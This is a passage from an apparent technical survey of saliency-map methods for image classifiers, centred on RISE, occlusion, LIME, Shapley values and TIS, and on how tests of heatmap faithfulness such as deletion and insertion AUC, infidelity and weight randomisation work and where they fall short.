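1. Draw a grid of 7×7 cells and set each cell to 1 (visible) or 0 (hidden) with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256×256 pixels, blending neighbouring values smoothly, and cut a 224×224 mask out of it at a random position. The random shift stops the cell borders from always falling in the same places.
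3. Multiply the image by the mask, which dims the hidden areas to zero. Run the classifier on the result and record the probability of the class.
4. Repeat with thousands of masks. Multiply each mask by its probability, add up the results and rescale the total.

Petsiuk and colleagues use a coarse grid because changing scattered single pixels can alter a network's output erratically, and because masking each pixel separately would create far too many possible masks to sample. A 7×7 grid has $2^{49}$ possible masks, about 560 trillion, compared with $2^{50176}$ for separate pixels.

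To see what the total estimates, suppose for now that every mask value is exactly 0 or 1. Let $f(I \odot M)$ be the class probability for image $I$ under mask $M$, and let $p$ be the probability that a pixel is visible. RISE defines the importance of pixel $\lambda$ as the expected class probability given that the pixel is visible:

$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\left[ f(I \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1 \right] = \sum_m f(I \odot m)\, \frac{P[M = m,\ M(\lambda) = 1]}{P[M(\lambda) = 1]}$$

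The sum covers every possible mask $m$. The numerator of the fraction is $P[M = m]$ if mask $m$ shows the pixel and zero if it doesn't, so it equals $m(\lambda)\,P[M = m]$. The denominator is $p$. This gives

$$S(\lambda) = \frac{1}{p} \sum_m f(I \odot m)\, m(\lambda)\, P[M = m] \approx \frac{1}{pN} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda)$$

where the last expression replaces the sum over all masks with an average over $N$ random ones. Suppose that four masks receive probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, and that only the first two show a certain pixel. With $p = 0.5$, its score is $(0.9 + 0.8)/(0.5 \times 4) = 0.85$, the mean of those two probabilities.

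Dividing by $p$ scales the whole map without changing the ranking of the pixels, so Jia and colleagues omit this step without harm. The smooth enlargement in step 2 matters slightly more because it produces mask values between 0 and 1. A half-dimmed pixel therefore counts half, and the score becomes a weighted average instead of a strict conditional expectation.

RISE uses the same masked images for every class, because only the mask weights change. In one of Petsiuk and colleagues' examples, a ResNet-50 assigned some probability to "cow" for a photograph of sheep. The maps showed that the model recognised only the white sheep as sheep and mistook a black one for a cow.

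### Three regions and four methods

Suppose an image has three regions. A and B are patches of snow, and C is sky, which doesn't affect the output of either of two classifiers. The first classifier outputs a wolf probability of 1 if A or B is visible, and 0 otherwise. The second outputs 1 only if both are visible, and 0 otherwise. RISE shows each region independently with probability one half, so there are eight equally likely masks.

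For the first classifier, every mask that shows A or B gives an output of 1, so A and B both score 1. Three quarters of the masks that show C also show at least one patch of snow, so C scores 0.75. For the second classifier, half the masks that show A also show B, and vice versa, so A and B both score 0.5. A quarter of the masks that show C also show both patches of snow, so C scores 0.25.

C has a positive score although it is irrelevant, because RISE's scores do not start from zero. Let $\bar{f}$ be the average output over all masks, and let $\beta$ be the average output when a region is visible minus the average when it is hidden. If the masks hide regions independently,

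$$S = \bar{f} + (1 - p)\,\beta$$

An irrelevant region has $\beta = 0$ and scores $\bar{f}$, and a region that counts against the class scores lower. With $p = 0.5$, $\beta$ is the Banzhaf value, a measure of voting power from game theory. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a survey of 26 explanation methods, notes that RISE resembles the Banzhaf value but ignores the masks that hide the region. The equation shows that ignoring those masks halves the differences between regions and adds the same constant to every score, so RISE ranks regions in the same order as the Banzhaf value.

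Occlusion, a simpler method, covers one part of the complete image at a time and records the drop in probability. Covering either patch of snow alone doesn't lower the first classifier's probability, so all three regions score 0. The second classifier needs both patches, so A and B each score 1.

Shapley values, also from game theory, are calculated by starting with everything hidden, revealing the regions in a random order, and crediting each region with the rise in output when it appears. A region's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. For the first classifier, the patch of snow revealed first gets all the credit, and for the second, the patch revealed second does, so A and B each score 0.5 for both classifiers. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the output for the full image and the output with everything hidden, but Banzhaf values may not.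 For example, if a classifier required all three regions, each would have a Shapley value of one third and a Banzhaf value of 0.25.

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME in the same paper as their snow classifier. LIME divides the image into superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels) and hides random sets of them. It then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which superpixels are visible, usually giving more weight to images that are close to the original. Each superpixel's coefficient is its score. *Explaining by Removing* proves that, without regularization, weighting all the images equally produces the Banzhaf values, which here are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for both classifiers. If only the full image and the images with one region hidden get any weight, the coefficients are occlusion's scores. KernelSHAP uses weights that produce Shapley values. For the first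 classifier, LIME's score for A could therefore be 0 or 0.5, depending on the weights the user chooses.

| Scores for A, B and C | A or B is enough | Both A and B are needed |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 1, 1, 0.75 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 |
| Occlusion | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| LIME with equal weights | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

All of these scores are correct, but they measure different properties of the same function. Occlusion's zeros correctly show that the first classifier would still output "wolf" without patch A, but they would mislead someone who wants to know whether it uses snow at all. RISE gives the average probability when a region is visible and the rest of the image is randomly masked, and Shapley values give each region's share of the total.

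RISE gives different values for the two classifiers, but its heatmaps may look the same. Software usually rescales a heatmap so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. Both of RISE's maps then become 1, 1, 0, and a viewer can't tell whether one patch of snow would have been enough.

The share of the image that the masks show also affects the result. For the first classifier, RISE's scores for A and C differ by $(1-p)^2$, which is 0.81 when $p = 0.1$, 0.25 when $p = 0.5$ and 0.01 when $p = 0.9$. The difference is small when most of the image is visible because, if one patch of snow is hidden, the other is nearly always visible. For the second classifier, the difference is $p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p = 0.5$ and smaller at higher or lower values, so no single value of $p$ is best for every classifier.

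### The original results

Petsiuk and colleagues compared RISE with occlusion, LIME and Grad-CAM on ImageNet, using two measures they introduced for the comparison. Deletion AUC is the average class probability as pixels are removed, most important first, so lower is better. Insertion AUC is the average class probability as pixels are added in the same order, so higher is better.

| | ResNet-50 deletion | ResNet-50 insertion | VGG16 deletion | VGG16 insertion |
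|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Occlusion | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |

RISE came first in every column, which helped to establish it as a standard method. However, the three perturbation methods used very different numbers of perturbed images. RISE used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, while LIME used 1,000 samples. The occlusion window was 64 pixels wide and moved in steps of 8 pixels, which gave only 441 positions. Some of RISE's lead over LIME and occlusion may be due to the larger number of images it used.

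Petsiuk and colleagues also measured how often the highest-scoring pixel fell inside a human-drawn box around the object, which tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. For VGG16 on the Pascal VOC photographs, the rate was 87% for RISE and 80% for the best method that uses the network's internals. For ResNet-50, it was 91% for class activation mapping and 89% for RISE.

### Sampling error

A heatmap from RISE is an estimate, so running it again with new masks gives a somewhat different map. With 4,000 masks and $p = 0.5$, each pixel is visible in about 2,000. The standard deviation of a quantity between 0 and 1 is at most 0.5, so the standard error of an average over those 2,000 masks is at most

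$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{2000}} \approx 0.011$$

This error can be larger than the differences within a map. If showing a region raises the average probability by 0.02, the region scores only 0.01 above the baseline $\bar{f}$, which is less than the possible error. Effects this small can easily occur when the evidence is spread over many regions. Halving the error takes four times as many masks.

RISE's formula adds a second source of noise because it divides by the expected number of masks that show a pixel rather than the actual number, which varies from pixel to pixel with a standard deviation of about 32. Suppose the classifier outputs 0.95 for every masked image. A pixel visible in 2,032 masks then scores 0.965, and one visible in 1,968 scores 0.935. After stretching, the map would have bright and dark areas even though no pixel affected the output. The smooth edges of RISE's masks reduce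 this effect but don't remove it.

*GeoXplain* (2026), which applies explanation methods to weather forecasting models, measured the correlation between pairs of RISE maps made from independent sets of masks. It averaged about 0.06 with 32 masks and 0.68 with 1,024, so the maps still differed considerably even with the larger sets. The test covered only nine cases, and an image classifier might need more or fewer masks to reach the same agreement.

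Averaging over a dataset can conceal errors in individual RISE maps. In Petsiuk and colleagues' three runs on ResNet-50, the mean deletion AUC varied by only 0.0005, because these errors largely cancel over thousands of images. They don't cancel when someone examines a single image. Petsiuk and colleagues reported that some maps were noisy, especially for images with objects of different sizes.

### When masking makes little difference

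Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, found that RISE sometimes gives nearly the same map whatever the image shows. This map resembles the average of all the masks, which is what the calculation above gives for a constant output. They counted a map as degraded if its correlation with the average mask exceeded 0.8, and found this in 7.4% of cases. It typically happened when the object filled the picture, so that the classifier could recognise it from any half of the image.

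RISE+ modifies RISE to try to correct for masked images that look unlike the training data. A second network gives each masked image a score from 0, for an image as abnormal as a completely grey one, to 1, for one at least as normal as the original. RISE+ multiplies the class probability by this score before adding up the masks. For degraded ImageNet cases with ResNet-50, the most salient pixel fell inside the object's bounding box in 95% of images with RISE+, compared with 79% with RISE, and the deletion AUC improved from 0.41 to 0.35. The gains were less consistent on ordinary images. The deletion AUC for ResNet-50 improved slightly on ImageNet, from 0.116 to 0.113, but worsened on Pascal VOC, from 0.187 to 0.212.

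The correction has a drawback that these figures do not measure. If the classifier's output hardly changes from mask to mask, nearly all the variation in the products comes from the second network, so the corrected map mainly shows which parts of the picture make it look normal to that network. This may be why the map finds the object so well, but it also makes the map weak evidence about what the original classifier uses.

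A more modest remedy is to divide each pixel's total by the number of masks that showed it. A classifier that always outputs 0.95 would then get a flat map. The map would not identify the important regions, but it would correctly show that hiding a random half of the image does not change the output. Masks that hide more than half would be more likely to reveal a difference.

### Cost and mask size

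Every mask requires a complete run of the classifier. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, timed 13 methods on eight networks. Grad-CAM took 0.03 seconds per image on average, RISE 0.67, LIME 1.5 and occlusion 11. Occlusion runs the classifier once per window position, and a window that moves in small steps has thousands of positions. Running masks in batches is much faster. *Making the Classification Explanation Faithful to the Confidence Score* reports that, on an older graphics processor, RISE took 51 seconds when it ran masks one at a time and 4 seconds in batches of 100, compared with 0.12 seconds for Grad-CAM.

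Computing exact Shapley values requires running the classifier on every combination of regions, so practical methods approximate them. FastSHAP trains a separate network that estimates them in a single pass. In *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, Alkhatib and Lowry (2025) tested FastSHAP, KernelSHAP and three gradient-based methods, but not RISE, with ResNet-50 classifiers on six datasets. They looked for small regions that were enough to preserve the predicted class, and FastSHAP consistently did best.

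RISE cannot resolve anything much smaller than the cells of its mask grid, as *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) points out. A finer grid would show more detail, but each cell would usually have a smaller effect on the output, so RISE would need more masks to distinguish that effect from noise. RISE's maps also tend to be diffuse. On a scale from 0 for a perfectly even map to 1 for a fully concentrated one, Nishankar and colleagues measured 0.02 to 0.04 for RISE and 0.76 to 0.90 for LIME. They caution against treating these scores as a ranking of quality, because the scores also depend on each method's resolution.

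These settings affect how to read Jia and colleagues' comparison, which uses RISE as a common control for all four architectures. They reason that if an architecture's customary method beats RISE, its advantage comes from its fit with the model's structure, and that if RISE does as well or better, the customary method adds no faithfulness. They used 4,000 masks on an 8×8 grid throughout. Even with identical settings, RISE's map can contain more signal for one network than for another, because one network's output may hardly respond to masks of this size while another's changes sharply. A customary method could therefore beat RISE simply because RISE's map was noisy.

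### Removing patches from a transformer

A vision transformer can process any number of patches, so a perturbation method can leave patches out instead of replacing them with a fill value. Englebert, Stassin and colleagues use this property in TIS (*Explaining through Transformer Input Sampling*). For each selection, TIS passes only 98 of the 196 patch vectors, with their position information, to the attention layers. It weights each selection by the resulting class probability, as RISE does, and divides each patch's total by the number of times the patch was present.

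TIS selects patches based on the network's internal activations, not at random. It collects activations from all layers, groups similar patterns into 1,024 clusters, and keeps the 98 patches with the highest values in each cluster. It is therefore a hybrid that measures outputs like a perturbation method but needs access to those activations.

On the vision transformer DeiT, with black as the fill value in the tests, TIS had an insertion AUC of 0.57 and a deletion AUC of 0.15. RISE had 0.55 and 0.25 with about four times as many masks. TIS differs from RISE in both how it chooses masks and how it removes patches, so this comparison cannot separate the two effects. ViT-CX, an earlier method, also derives its masks from the network's activations but applies them to the pixels. It scored 0.51 and 0.20, worse than TIS on both measures, which suggests that leaving patches out helps, although the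 two methods differ in other ways too.

TIS avoids the fill value, but a transformer that always received 196 patches in training may also respond unusually to 98. Englebert and colleagues note that the method does not apply directly to hierarchical transformers such as Swin.

### Searching for masks

Many runs with random masks test uninformative combinations, so other methods search for useful ones. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two early examples. Meaningful perturbations adjust a smooth mask until it suppresses the prediction while removing as little of the image as possible. Extremal perturbations fix the mask's area and look for the mask of that size with the greatest effect.

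These methods look for the smallest set of regions whose removal destroys the wolf prediction, or the smallest set that preserves it. If the classifier needs both patches of snow, A and B, removing either one destroys the prediction, and both must be kept to preserve it. If either patch is enough, both must be removed to destroy the prediction, and keeping either one preserves it. A search for the smallest sufficient set may then return A and omit B, even though the classifier treats them identically. *Explaining by Removing* points out this risk for features that carry the same information.

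*Making the Classification Explanation Faithful to the Confidence Score* introduced the Metropolis-Hastings Explainer in 2026. It looks for masks that keep the class probability close to its original value. If the original probability of "wolf" is 0.6 and a mask raises it to 0.9 by hiding evidence for "husky", RISE gives that mask 1.5 times the weight of a mask that leaves the probability at 0.6. The Metropolis-Hastings Explainer, with its default tolerance of 0.1, rejects the mask because its explanation is meant to account for a probability of 0.6, including the evidence that keeps it from being higher. It creates each mask by modifying the last one it accepted, so it can't easily process masks in parallel. It took 62 seconds per image, compared with 4 seconds for RISE running in batches on the same hardware.

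*Less is More* (2025) criticises sampling-based estimates for producing noisy maps and instead selects a small set of regions. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang et al., 2026) reports that search-based methods now achieve the best combinations of insertion and deletion scores. These methods search by masking regions and measuring how the output changes, almost as the two tests do. Their high scores show that the search succeeds by that standard, but they indicate greater faithfulness only to the extent that the tests measure it.

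## How is faithfulness measured?

Researchers test heatmaps indirectly because no record exists of what a classifier used to label a photograph. Some tests change the image and compare the classifier's response with the heatmap's scores. Others change the network's weights, compare the heatmap with a human-drawn outline, or check whether similar images get similar heatmaps. These tests measure different properties, and a heatmap can do well on one and badly on another.

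### Deletion and insertion

To compute a deletion AUC, a program removes pixels in batches, highest-ranked first, and records the class probability at each step. The AUC is the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels removed. For the insertion AUC, the program starts with an empty or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order.

Suppose an image has four equal regions, A, B, C and D, which add 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 to the wolf probability. Removing them in that order gives probabilities of 1.0, 0.4, 0.1, 0 and 0. Straight lines between these points divide the area into four strips, each 0.25 wide and as high as the average of its two ends:

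$$0.25 \times (0.7 + 0.25 + 0.05 + 0) = 0.25$$

The reverse order, D, C, B, A, gives probabilities of 1.0, 1.0, 0.9, 0.6 and 0:

$$0.25 \times (1.0 + 0.95 + 0.75 + 0.3) = 0.75$$

These are the best and worst possible results for this classifier. With the same fill value, the insertion AUC is 0.75 for the good order and 0.25 for the bad one.

The two measures can disagree when regions interact. In the example of the two snow classifiers, from the comparison of RISE with other methods, A and B are patches of snow and C is irrelevant sky. The order A, C, B wrongly ranks the sky above the second patch of snow.

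| Order | Either patch is enough: deletion | Either patch is enough: insertion | Both are needed: deletion | Both are needed: insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| A, C, B | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

If either patch is enough, only deletion detects the mistake, because restoring A alone brings the probability to 1. If both are needed, only insertion detects it, because removing A alone brings the probability to 0. More generally, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) explain in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that deletion-type tests measure whether the output depends on the selected features, while insertion-type tests measure whether those features are enough to support it.

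### Why the scores need a random-order baseline

A deletion AUC of 0.25 is hard to interpret without knowing how the classifier responds to damage in general. If a classifier's probability falls from 1 to 0 as soon as any of the four regions disappears, every deletion order gets an AUC of 0.125. If the probability stays at 1 until the last region disappears, every order gets 0.875. The first score looks excellent and the second terrible, but neither depends on the heatmap.

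The remedy is to also remove the regions in random order and average the results. In the four-region example, each random removal lowers the probability by 0.25 on average, so the average curve is 1.0, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0 and the area under it is 0.5. The good order scores 0.25 better than this baseline and the bad order 0.25 worse. For the other two classifiers, every heatmap scores the same as the baseline.

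The original RISE results show why this matters when comparing networks. All four methods had lower deletion AUCs on VGG16 than on ResNet-50, which suggests better heatmaps, but also lower insertion AUCs, which suggests worse ones. A simpler explanation is that VGG16 gives lower probabilities to altered images whatever the heatmap. Petsiuk and colleagues said ResNet-50 had better values because it is the better classifier, but only its insertion values were better. They did not test a random pixel order, so their results show that RISE beat the other methods but not how far any of them beat chance.

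How quickly the classifier's probability falls as pixels are removed also depends on what the image shows. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, studied satellite images, in which one type of land can fill the whole picture. In one example, the probability of "agricultural land" was still 0.64 after they removed the half of the pixels that Grad-CAM scored highest. The remaining farmland was probably enough for the classifier, so a slow decline does not prove that the heatmap was poor.

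The random baseline is also fairer if it removes blocks similar in size to the connected areas removed when following most heatmaps. Removing scattered pixels leaves a speckled image, which can affect a network differently. For photographs whose subject is usually in the middle, a fixed blob at the centre would be a stricter baseline, because it may beat a random order without using any information about the classifier.

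### Testing the size of the scores

Deletion and insertion use only the order of the scores. If the correct scores for the four regions are 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, a heatmap with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0 gets the same deletion AUC as the correct one. Yet it makes C look almost as important as A.

Correlation tests can detect this error. The simplest test removes one region at a time and correlates the drops in probability with the heatmap's scores. Other versions remove several pixels together and use the sum of their scores, including the faithfulness estimate, which Klotz and colleagues define using the highest-scoring pixels. This estimate becomes unstable when removing a few pixels barely changes the output, as in the farmland image, because a correlation needs both quantities to vary.

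Correlation ignores the scale of the scores and any constant added to all of them. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a stricter measure, infidelity, which is the average squared difference between the change that the heatmap predicts and the change that occurs:

$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\left[ \left( I^{\top}\Phi - \left[ f(x) - f(x - I) \right] \right)^2 \right]$$

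Here $\Phi$ is the heatmap, $f$ is the classifier's output and $I$ is a random change subtracted from the image $x$. If the change hides whole regions and the scores are in units of probability, the predicted drop is the sum of the hidden regions' scores. Lower values are better. The table compares four heatmaps for the four-region classifier. The last two measures are computed by hiding one region at a time.

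| Heatmap | Scores for A, B, C and D | Deletion AUC | Correlation | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct contributions | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| RISE without sampling error | 0.8, 0.65, 0.55, 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.154 |
| Right order, wrong sizes | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.175 |
| Blank | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 on average | undefined | 0.115 |

A blank heatmap does better than RISE on infidelity, even though RISE puts the regions in the right order with the right spacing between their scores. This happens because RISE's scores are average probabilities rather than predicted drops in the output. Infidelity is a fair test only for scores that are meant to predict changes in the output. Researchers have to shift or rescale other heatmaps before including them, and the result then depends partly on that conversion.

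The way a test changes the image can also determine which method scores best. Yeh and colleagues proved that, with suitable scaling, the gradient has the lowest infidelity for vanishingly small changes to single pixels. Occlusion has the lowest when the test hides one feature at a time, and Shapley values do for a particular weighting of feature combinations. If either patch of snow is enough for the classifier to predict "wolf", a blank heatmap gets a perfect infidelity of 0 when the test hides one region at a time. Yeh and colleagues suggest hiding square patches in images, because removing random single pixels loses little information when their neighbours remain.

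### Scrambling the weights

A heatmap can score well on all these tests without depending on what the network learned. An edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines, produces images that look much like some popular heatmaps. If a classifier relies on objects with clear outlines, an edge map may also rank the important pixels fairly high.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, designed a test called parameter randomisation. They made a heatmap for a trained network, replaced the weights of its last layer with random values, and made the heatmap again. They repeated this for each layer below until no learned weights were left. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the rest intact. If the heatmap stays the same, it cannot depend on the weights that changed.

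Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation, had the same problem. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise their training images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit.

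They did not apply the test to RISE or attention rollout, but some results follow from how these methods work. Rollout does not use the logits, so randomising the layer that computes them cannot change its heatmap. RISE depends on the weights only through the network's outputs. If a network with random weights gives nearly the same output for every masked image, RISE's map will be close to the average mask plus sampling noise. RISE would then pass the test easily, but passing would not show that its map for the trained network was accurate.

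### Disputes about the randomisation test

Researchers disagree about how to compare the heatmaps from before and after randomisation. Adebayo and colleagues tested integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one, and could still see the outline of a bird after randomising several blocks of layers. The rank correlation between the heatmaps also remained high when they compared absolute scores, but it fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random when they included the signs. The method could therefore pass or fail depending on whether the comparison kept the signs.

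*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) showed that the structural similarity index, a common similarity measure, also favours noise. Two heatmaps of random noise are uncorrelated, so their similarity is near zero, which the randomization test counts as success. Gradients in deep networks are often noisy, which may partly explain why they do so well on the test.

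Binder and colleagues also objected to randomising from the top down. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can use it, whatever its weights, so a faithful heatmap should give the lake a low score both before and after randomisation. In ResNets, skip connections also carry information around each block of layers. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the network's logits remained strongly correlated with the original ones. Because the network still behaved much as before, a faithful heatmap should not have changed much.

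These objections may explain a conflict between tests. Guided backpropagation did worse than three gradient-based methods under randomisation, but clearly better when Binder and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring patches with blurred ones and measured the drop in the output. The second result does not fully show that the method is faithful, since a map of outlines could also find patches that matter. Binder and colleagues accept that changing the weights should change the explanation, but they recommend using the randomisation test only to check whether it does, not to rank the methods that pass. Some researchers still treat the amount of change as a graded score. For example, Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, report more change for ResNet-101 than for ResNet-18 with most methods. By Binder and colleagues'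 argument, this difference could reflect noise or architecture rather than faithfulness.

The result can also depend on the task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so trained and random networks might both respond to it, and their heatmaps could correctly look alike. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, avoided this by placing two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and training a network to name only the object from one group. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both photographs for a random one. These results are example heatmaps rather than average scores, but they show that guided backpropagation does not always ignore the weights. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test may be too weak to distinguish methods, since both methods they tried passed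 on these tasks.

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed two fixes. The first averages heatmaps over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing them, and randomises the layers from the bottom up. On VGG-16, this reduced the largest gap in similarity between methods from about 0.38 to 0.34, so noise accounted for only a small part of the gap. The second randomises the whole network and measures how much the entropy (disorder) of the heatmap's values rises. No method consistently came first across the four combinations of network and dataset. This second fix avoids comparing pairs of heatmaps, but assumes that a random network should produce a more disordered map.

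### Localisation

Localisation measures compare a heatmap with the position of an object. The pointing game checks whether the highest value lies inside a box around the object. Other measures compute the overlap between the highlighted area and a mask, an outline that marks the object pixel by pixel. Relevance rank accuracy selects as many top-scoring pixels as the mask contains and reports the share that fall inside it. If the mask $G$ contains $K$ pixels and $P_K$ is the set of the $K$ highest-scoring pixels,

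$$\mathrm{RRA} = \frac{|P_K \cap G|}{K}$$

These measures also need a random baseline. On average, a heatmap of random values gets a relevance rank accuracy equal to the share of the image that the mask covers. If the mask covers the whole image, as it can in a satellite image, every heatmap gets a perfect score.

Cedro and Chlebus tested five explanation methods on 11 networks. On photographs of pets, where the masks covered 30% of the image on average, relevance rank accuracy ranged from 0.29 to 0.46, so the lowest scores were no better than chance. On chest X-rays showing a collapsed lung, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.03, but the masks covered only 1.4% of the image, so random heatmaps would score about 0.014. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the networks may have relied on evidence outside the marked areas, but note that small masks make the measure very sensitive to slight errors in position.

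Even a score far above chance measures only plausibility unless there is separate evidence that the classifier uses the object. The grid pointing game is designed to provide that evidence. It joins images of different classes into a grid and measures what share of a heatmap's positive scores for one class falls in that class's cell. In a 3×3 grid, a map with evenly spread scores would get one ninth. Böhle and colleagues use this test for B-cos networks.

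The grid pointing game assumes that the evidence for "wolf" lies somewhere in the wolf's cell, whether in the wolf or in the snow around it. If another cell contains a ski slope and the classifier treats snow as evidence for "wolf", a faithful heatmap loses points for highlighting the slope. The test also shows the network an unusual composite image and does not measure the heatmap's accuracy within a cell.

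### Stability

Stability measures how much a heatmap changes when the image changes slightly. Yeh and colleagues define max-sensitivity as the largest change in the heatmap over all images within a small distance $r$ of the original:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max} = \max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \left\| \Phi(y) - \Phi(x) \right\|$$

Related measures use the average change, or divide the change in the heatmap by the change in the image. A low value is desirable if the classifier processes the images in the same way. But a heatmap that never changes gets a perfect score of zero whatever the classifier does, and a faithful heatmap should change when a small change to the image makes the classifier rely on something else.

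The explanation method can also cause instability, so a stability test of RISE has to separate sampling error from the effect of changing the image. Yeh and colleagues found that averaging heatmaps over similar images made the heatmaps more stable and usually reduced their infidelity. Stability and faithfulness can therefore improve together, but too much averaging would remove real differences between images.

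### What each measure can show

None of these tests retrains the network. Other metrics remove the pixels that a heatmap ranks highest and then retrain the network, to avoid testing the original network on unfamiliar images.

| Measure | What it changes | What it assumes | What a good score shows | What a good score does not show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion AUC | Removes pixels, highest-ranked first | The probability falls because information is missing, not because the image looks strange | If it beats a random order, the output depends on the top-ranked pixels | That the scores have the right sizes, or that the top pixels are enough |
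| Insertion AUC | Restores pixels, highest-ranked first | The network responds normally to partial images | If it beats a random order, the top-ranked pixels support the class early on | That the heatmap includes all the evidence |
| Correlation tests | Remove single regions or sets of pixels | Adding up scores is a reasonable way to predict joint effects | Larger scores go with larger drops | That the scores have the right scale, or that the network adds up evidence in this way |
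| Infidelity | Applies a chosen set of changes | The scores are predictions of changes in the output | The scores predict the effects of those changes | That they predict the effects of other changes |
| Parameter randomisation | Replaces learned weights with random ones | The new weights change what the network responds to | The heatmap depends on the weights | That the heatmap is accurate, since noise can also pass |
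| Pointing game and mask overlap | Nothing | The classifier uses the marked object | The heatmap highlights the object | That the classifier uses the object |
| Grid pointing game | Joins images of different classes | Evidence for a class lies only in its own cell | The heatmap separates the classes | That it is accurate within a cell or on ordinary images |
| Stability | Alters the image slightly | The classifier treats the altered image in the same way | Similar images get similar heatmaps | That any of those heatmaps is faithful |

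## How much do the scores depend on how pixels are removed?

A classifier needs a value for every pixel, so anyone running a deletion or insertion test has to choose what replaces the missing pixels, such as black, the dataset's mean colour or a blurred copy of the image. If covering the snow in a wolf photograph with a black rectangle lowers the wolf probability from 0.9 to 0.3, the cause may be the lost evidence or the unfamiliar rectangle. Researchers call this the out-of-distribution problem, because the altered image is unlike the images in the training data.

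As a rough check, one can cover an equally large piece of empty sky. If the probability then falls to 0.4, the rectangle itself probably explains most of the original drop. The probability doesn't have to drop, however, since networks can also be confident about images that make no sense. Qiu and colleagues mention a classifier of handwritten digits that gave its answer a probability of 91% when shown pure random noise. They argue that strange inputs distort RISE's heatmaps and the tests used to grade them in the same way.

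### Eleven ways to remove a pixel

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, measured how much the choice of fill affects the scores. They computed 14,000 explanations for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and scored them with 11 fills, including black, a random colour, random noise, the mean colour of the dataset or of the image, and shuffled pixels. They repeated the experiment on a vision transformer, using nine fills and 6,000 explanations.

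On both networks, the ranking of methods by deletion score changed greatly with the fill, so a researcher could favour a method by choosing a fill that suits it. The ranking by insertion score was much more stable on ResNet-50, though somewhat less so on the transformer.

A stable ranking can still be wrong. Picard and colleagues also measured how unusual each altered image was to the network, using the distance between the network's internal features for that image and those for the nearest training image. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, while 80% of the deletion score came from images that were still fairly normal. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of fill, and they infer that it gives the best scores to whichever method gets the network out of this unfamiliar state in the fewest steps, whatever the fill.

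The 80% figure for deletion is less reassuring than it seems, because it does not show whether the probability falls because evidence was removed or because the altered image looks strange. Most of the area under the curve builds up at the start, when the image is nearly intact and the probability is high, but methods differ in how soon the probability falls.

No fill is neutral even for a very simple classifier. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of pixel brightnesses, where 0 is black and 1 is white. Replacing pixel $i$, with weight $w_i$ and brightness $x_i$, by a fill of brightness $b$ lowers the output by

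$$w_i\,(x_i - b)$$

Suppose one pixel has weight 2 and brightness 0.6, and another has weight 1 and brightness 0.8. Replacing each with black lowers the output by 1.2 and 0.8 respectively, so the first pixel matters more. Replacing each with a mid-grey of 0.5 lowers it by 0.2 and 0.3, so the second matters more. Both rankings are correct, but one compares the effects of turning the pixels black and the other compares the effects of turning them grey.

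Picard and colleagues prove that, for classifiers of this kind and a black fill, RISE (without sampling error), occlusion and integrated gradients all give the best possible deletion order. They also state that ranking pixels by their weights is best when "removal" means adding random brightness between 0 and 1, but their proof has a sign error. Adding brightness to a pixel with a positive weight raises the output, so this order gives the worst deletion score. It would be best if the noise were subtracted. Their broader conclusion still holds, because the best order depends on the fill.

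### Why architectures react differently

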